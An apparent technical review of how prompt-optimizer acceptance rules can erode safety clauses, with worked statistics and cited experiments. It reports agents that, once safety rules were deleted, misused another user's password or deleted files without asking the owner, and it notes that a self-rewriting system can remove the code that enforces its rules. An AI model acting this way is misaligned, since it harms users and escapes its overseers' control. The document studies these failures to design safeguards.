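Suppose an optimizer proposes deleting the safety clause in the running example. The deletion changes 13 answers, improving 8 and worsening 5. A keep-if-better rule would accept the deletion, but other acceptance rules might reject it.

### Five acceptance rules

- **Keep if better:** accept any change that raises the score. Here 84 beats 81, so the clause goes.
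- **Fixed paired test:** choose the number of questions in advance, and accept only if a one-sided McNemar's test is significant at the 5% level. With 13 changed answers, the new prompt has to win at least 10.
- **Select, then confirm:** pick the best candidate on half of the questions, and accept it only if it also beats the current prompt on the other half.
- **Prior-based threshold:** use the effects of earlier changes to decide how large a measured gain has to be.
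- **Sequential betting test:** add up the evidence one question at a time and stop as soon as it is strong enough. Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposed this rule for prompt optimizers.

Hu and Tang give a formula for the prior-based threshold. With one candidate, the measured gain has to exceed

−μ × *e*²/*s*²,

where μ is the average true effect of past proposals, *s* is the standard deviation of those effects, and *e* is the standard error of the measured gain. Suppose past deletions lowered accuracy by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. In the example *e*² is about 13 squared points, so the threshold is 3.25 points and the 3-point gain falls just short. With 1,000 questions the threshold would be about 0.3 points.

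If past deletions had no effect on average, the threshold is zero and the rule is to accept any deletion that improves measured accuracy. The formula maximizes expected accuracy, and deleting a clause that has no effect on accuracy doesn't lower it.

### How PACE works

PACE starts with a wealth of 1. Each time the two prompts disagree on a question, it bets half its current wealth on the new prompt. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. PACE accepts the change as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and rejects it if the questions run out first.

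Eight wins and five losses give a final wealth of 1.5⁸ × 0.5⁵, or 0.8, so PACE would normally keep the clause. But if all eight wins came first, the wealth would reach 25.6 and PACE would accept the deletion before any loss occurred. Only one of the 1,287 possible orders leads to acceptance.

If the new prompt is no better than the old one, the bets are fair at best, because the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1. In a fair game, wealth that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, which gives PACE its 5% guarantee. The guarantee holds even if the developer checks the wealth after every question and stops whenever she likes, which would invalidate an ordinary significance test.

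The guarantee covers one candidate, and Shawn states that it doesn't cover a whole run. Over ten useless deletions, the risk of at least one false alarm could again reach 40%. Hu and Tang add that picking the best of several candidates before testing, or reusing questions between rounds, invalidates the guarantee even for a single decision.

*SGM* (2025) limits error across the whole run by dividing a fixed error budget among all the decisions. With ten planned deletions at 0.5% each, PACE's wealth would have to reach 200, which requires at least 14 straight wins instead of 8. A related correction that Shawn tried was so strict at one setting that it missed a real gain of about 57 points.

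All the stricter rules miss more real gains. The table assumes that 13 answers change, as in the example, and that the optimizer proposes only this deletion.

| Rule | Wins needed out of 13 | Chance of deleting a clause with no cost | Chance of deleting a clause that costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep if better | 7 | 50% | 80% |
| Select, then confirm | Depends on the split | 42% | 65% |
| Prior-based threshold (3.25 points) | 9 | 13% | 40% |
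| Fixed paired test | 10 | 5% | 20% |
| PACE | 11, or fewer if they come early | 1% | 8% |

More questions would help every rule, but PACE's fixed bet limits how much they help it. Because a loss shrinks the wealth more than a win grows it, the wealth tends to grow only if the new prompt wins more than 63% of the disagreements. With a true 3-point gain and a 13% disagreement rate, the new prompt wins only 61.5%, so PACE would miss the gain about a third of the time even with unlimited questions. Betting 23% of the wealth each time would fix this, and accepting the change would then take about 900 questions on average.

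### Removing a planted instruction

Shawn tested PACE in June 2026 on small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. In each round, another model generated one edit to the prompt, and the acceptance rule used results on 40 questions to accept or reject it. Shawn then checked every accepted edit on 120 separate questions and counted the edit as a false commit if accuracy hadn't risen.

In the first experiment, the starting prompt contained an instruction that badly hurt the models' performance on school mathematics. Removing it raised accuracy by about 57 points for the 1.5B model and 74 for the 3B model. With keep-if-better, 42% of the accepted edits were false commits for the 1.5B model and 30% for the 3B model. PACE and a fixed paired test each accepted only the one valuable removal in each run.

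Final accuracy differed less. The 1.5B model gained the same amount under both rules. The 3B model gained 74 points with PACE and 54 with keep-if-better, but the keep-if-better runs varied so much that the difference could be chance. When Shawn inserted a milder instruction that lowered accuracy by 18 points, keep-if-better recovered all 18 and PACE recovered 14.

A second experiment had no planted instruction, and the models' answers varied randomly from run to run. Keep-if-better accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, of which 72% to 100% were false commits. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run.

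The planted instruction closely resembles a safety clause that really does make answers to ordinary questions much worse. PACE removed the planted instruction every time, and it would remove such a safety clause just as reliably, because the test uses only the answers to ordinary questions.

### Why stricter rules didn't improve whole runs

In Hu and Tang's preregistered runs, none of the stricter rules tested reliably beat keep-if-better on final held-out accuracy. With 16 selection questions, the prior-based rule scored 2.1 points lower than keep-if-better (95% interval from 4.3 lower to 0.1 higher), and select-then-confirm scored 1.6 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The fixed paired test missed real gains on TREC, where it scored 7.4 points lower than keep-if-better with the 1.5B model and 12.3 lower with the 7B model.

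Hu and Tang tested PACE only on single decisions with new questions. With 16 questions, the average decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points under keep-if-better and raised it by 0.02 under PACE, which rarely accepted anything. With 128 questions, the average decision raised accuracy slightly under both rules, by 0.50 points under keep-if-better and 0.43 under PACE.

These results are compatible with Shawn's for three reasons:

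- **They measure different outcomes.** An edit that leaves accuracy unchanged counts as a false commit for Shawn, but has no effect on the final accuracy that Hu and Tang measured.
- **The real gains differ in size.** A 57-point gain is obvious on 40 questions. On 16 questions, a fixed paired test needs at least five wins and no losses, a gain of 31 points, and the improvements on TREC mostly came in smaller steps.
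- **Hu and Tang reused the questions.** Lock-in may have made keep-if-better more cautious, which would leave the stricter rules fewer bad edits to prevent.

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) replaces SkillOpt's keep-if-better rule with a stricter paired test that also penalizes edits for breaking answers that were right before. It reports that final scores rose in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 8.7 points on average. The paired comparison with its penalty contributed about 6.2 of those points, and the significance test contributed 2.5.

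The tables in *SAGE* give no margins of error, whereas Hu and Tang fixed their design in advance and ran each setting eight times. But *SAGE* covers newer models and harder tasks, where edits accepted by the keep-if-better rule made up to 46% of previously correct answers wrong. Strict rules may well help more when bad edits cause that many errors.

Each false commit on a safety clause can remove protection, which is a good reason to use a strict rule for safety text even if the rule doesn't improve final accuracy.

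### Measuring the result of a run

Whichever rule the optimizer uses, the developer can check the reported gain on questions not used for selection. Hu and Tang did this with 64 such questions, scoring only the starting instruction and the one in place after 19 rounds. In loops with 16 selection questions, the check cut the root-mean-square error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points and removed its average bias. It took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the number used by the loop.

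An error of 5.7 points is still about as large as the average true gain in those runs, 6.2 points. A small audit can also be less accurate than the loop's own report. In loops with 256 selection questions, the report was off by 4.7 points and the 64-question audit by 6.7. The developer needs several hundred unused questions to measure a gain of a few points.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate correction called SIREN. After the search ends, SIREN takes a fixed shortlist of prompts and a set of unused questions. It repeatedly splits the questions in two, uses one part to weight each prompt and the other to measure the weighted score, and averages the results. It also calculates a confidence interval that accounts for the selection.

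Tests of SIREN covered mathematics and law questions, with eleven open models and two search methods. The winning prompt's score on the questions used to select it was too high by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. However, the reference value used SIREN's own weighting, which is very even at the setting used in the tests. With two prompts that scored 84% and 81%, the first would get a weight of about 51% and the second 49%.

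SIREN's figure therefore describes roughly the average prompt on the shortlist. A developer who will ship one prompt should choose it first, then score it once on unused questions. Neither method provides a rule for deciding whether to accept a deletion.

### What the accuracy score leaves out

Suppose the developer tests 10,000 new questions and confirms that the clause lowers accuracy by 3 points. She still doesn't know what the clause prevents, because all of those questions are harmless. She couldn't learn this by testing more such questions or using a stricter significance level.

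*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an optimizer can remove any safety text in a prompt if doing so raises the task score. Similarly, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) says that when agents edit their own memories, checking the edits for lost performance doesn't establish that safety properties survive.

The most direct test of this problem is by So, Liu and Long (2026) in *Masked Erosion*. They gave agents four written safety rules, proposed deleting one per round, and recorded which deletions each acceptance rule allowed. Most rounds used 40 new tasks, about a tenth of which contained a trap.

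In one environment, the trap was another user's password in the agent's notes, and deleting a rule hardly changed the success rate. Keep-if-better accepted 48% of the deletions, about what chance would produce, while a paired test accepted 4%. After eight rounds, the agent misused the password in more than 5% of trap tasks in five of the six keep-if-better loops and in none of the six paired-test loops.

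In the other environment, agents cleaned up computer files and had only three steps per task, so following the rules made tasks harder to complete. An agent running DeepSeek completed 30% of ordinary tasks with all four rules and 100% with none. One rule told the agent to ask the owner before deleting anything, and for three of the models it was the only rule that prevented the harm on its own. The paired test accepted 15 of 20 proposals to delete this rule from the full prompt. The test guarded against deletions that seemed to help only by chance, but it approved deletions that brought a real gain.

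Using more tasks per round made this worse. When that rule lowered scores by 15 points, paired-test loops with 20 tasks per round left all six prompts protected, while loops with 40 tasks left none protected. A larger sample lets the test detect smaller drops in score, so the loop can delete rules that lower scores by less.

These experiments show which deletions the acceptance rules allow, but not how often real optimizers propose them. In three runs of GEPA, the final prompts kept every safety rule word for word.

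### Protecting the clause from edits

The simplest safeguard is to stop the optimizer from changing the safety clauses. In four loops where a model freely rewrote the prompt, So and colleagues restored the original safety text after every edit. The final prompts had the highest success rate of any group of free-rewriting loops and caused no harm with the original model. In the file-cleaning environment, protecting only the rule about asking the owner kept all six loops safe but lowered ordinary success by 5 points.

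The optimizer must not be able to change the protection. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a program that can rewrite all of its own code can also rewrite any rule stored there, along with the code that enforces it. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that can edit its own prompts and tools but not the files that score and approve those edits. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) adds fixed checks on each proposed prompt edit, and a judge model cannot overrule a rejection. Either system could easily include a check that the three safety clauses are still present, word for word.

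Protecting a safety clause from deletion doesn't guarantee safe behavior, because new text elsewhere in the prompt can work against it. Two of the three GEPA prompts gained an instruction to log in with whatever credentials were in the notes. The original model still behaved safely, but a weaker model misused credentials in 7 of 80 runs with those two prompts and in none of 80 with the starting prompt.

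Protecting clauses from deletion also keeps bad ones in the prompt. If a protected clause really lowers completion by 3 percentage points and the product handles 10,000 tasks a day, users get 300 more failures every day. A clause can also do harm directly, for example by making the model withhold urgent medical information. People therefore need a way to change protected clauses. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) cautiously removes unsafe instructions from an agent's saved skills by deleting the smallest harmful span or narrowing a rule that is too general, then checking the result again. The same approach would suit a safety clause that makes the model refuse too much.

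### Adding a safety test

A safety test lets the optimizer propose deletions but rejects those that cause harm. It needs tasks that the clause is meant to handle, and its own sample size. If deleting the clause causes new harm in a share *h* of such tasks, the chance of seeing at least one case in *k* tasks is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*k*.

For *h* = 2%, the developer needs about 80 tasks for an 80% chance of seeing at least one new harm, and about 150 for a 95% chance. Adding a few trap tasks to the selection set is therefore not nearly enough. In the password environment, deleting a rule while the remaining rules still worked caused new harm in about 1.6% of trap tasks. With the four trap tasks in a typical batch, the developer would see that harm about 6% of the time.

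Overlapping clauses are a harder problem. If two clauses each prevent the same harm, deleting either one doesn't change the test results, but the prompt then depends on the other to prevent that harm. When So and colleagues ran 120 trap tasks on each candidate prompt, all six loops stayed safe with the original model. With a weaker model, the final prompts led to misuse in 21% of runs.

A stricter version of the test also removes each remaining rule in turn and requires every resulting prompt to be safe. This version cut misuse with the weaker model to 4%, but it needs 30 more trap tasks per rule. In the file-cleaning environment, it kept three of the four rules, which lowered ordinary success by 35 points. With two stronger models, misuse differed little between prompts, so the stricter test matters most if the developer may later switch to a cheaper model.

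### Requiring human review

A human reviewer can weigh a benefit that no test measures, such as avoiding a rare but fatal error. Ganesan's system holds an edit for human review if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises by more than 0.3. This helps catch faulty scoring, but a gain of 0.03 from deleting a safety clause would not trigger a review. The system should hold edits to safety text based on their wording, whatever their effect on the score.

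The workload should be manageable if people review only edits that have already passed the accuracy test. In Hu and Tang's main experiment, keep-if-better loops accepted about two to seven edits per run, out of up to 80 candidates, and only some edits would touch safety text.

It is less certain how reliable the reviews would be. In a study by So and colleagues, a model judged whether rewrites weakened a safety check, and 13 of the 17 rewrites it flagged had made the check stricter. People may do better, but neither study measured how often they catch a bad deletion. A reviewer who sees only a higher score and a shorter prompt has little reason to refuse the deletion, so the request should state what the clause is for and include the safety results.

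### A procedure for the running example

1. **Protect the three safety clauses.** Let the optimizer edit the other seven clauses, and send any proposal to change a safety clause to a person.
2. **Keep the clause for now.** Eight wins and five losses are weak evidence of a cost. If a 3-point cost wouldn't justify deleting the clause anyway, she can stop here.
3. **Measure the cost on new questions.** She needs about 1,100 for a fixed paired test, or about 1,500 to test all three safety clauses. If the result isn't significant, she keeps the clause.
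4. **Look for a cheaper repair.** If the cost is real, she compares the clause with paraphrases and placebos and checks for formatting errors. A shorter or narrower version may keep the protection and recover the accuracy.
5. **Test safety without the clause.** She runs at least 150 tasks of the kind that the clause covers, both with it and without it. She then repeats the test without the clause while removing each of the other two safety clauses in turn, and on any model that she may switch to.
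6. **Ask the person responsible for safety to decide.** Suppose the product handles 10,000 tasks a day, and 10 of them are dangerous requests. If the clause lowers harmful replies to those requests from 20% to 2%, deleting it would mean 300 more completed tasks a day and about two more harmful replies. That could be acceptable if the harm is a rude message, but not if it is a wrong dose for a child.
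7. **Check the final prompt.** She compares it with the original on several hundred unused questions, and repeats the safety test whenever the model changes.
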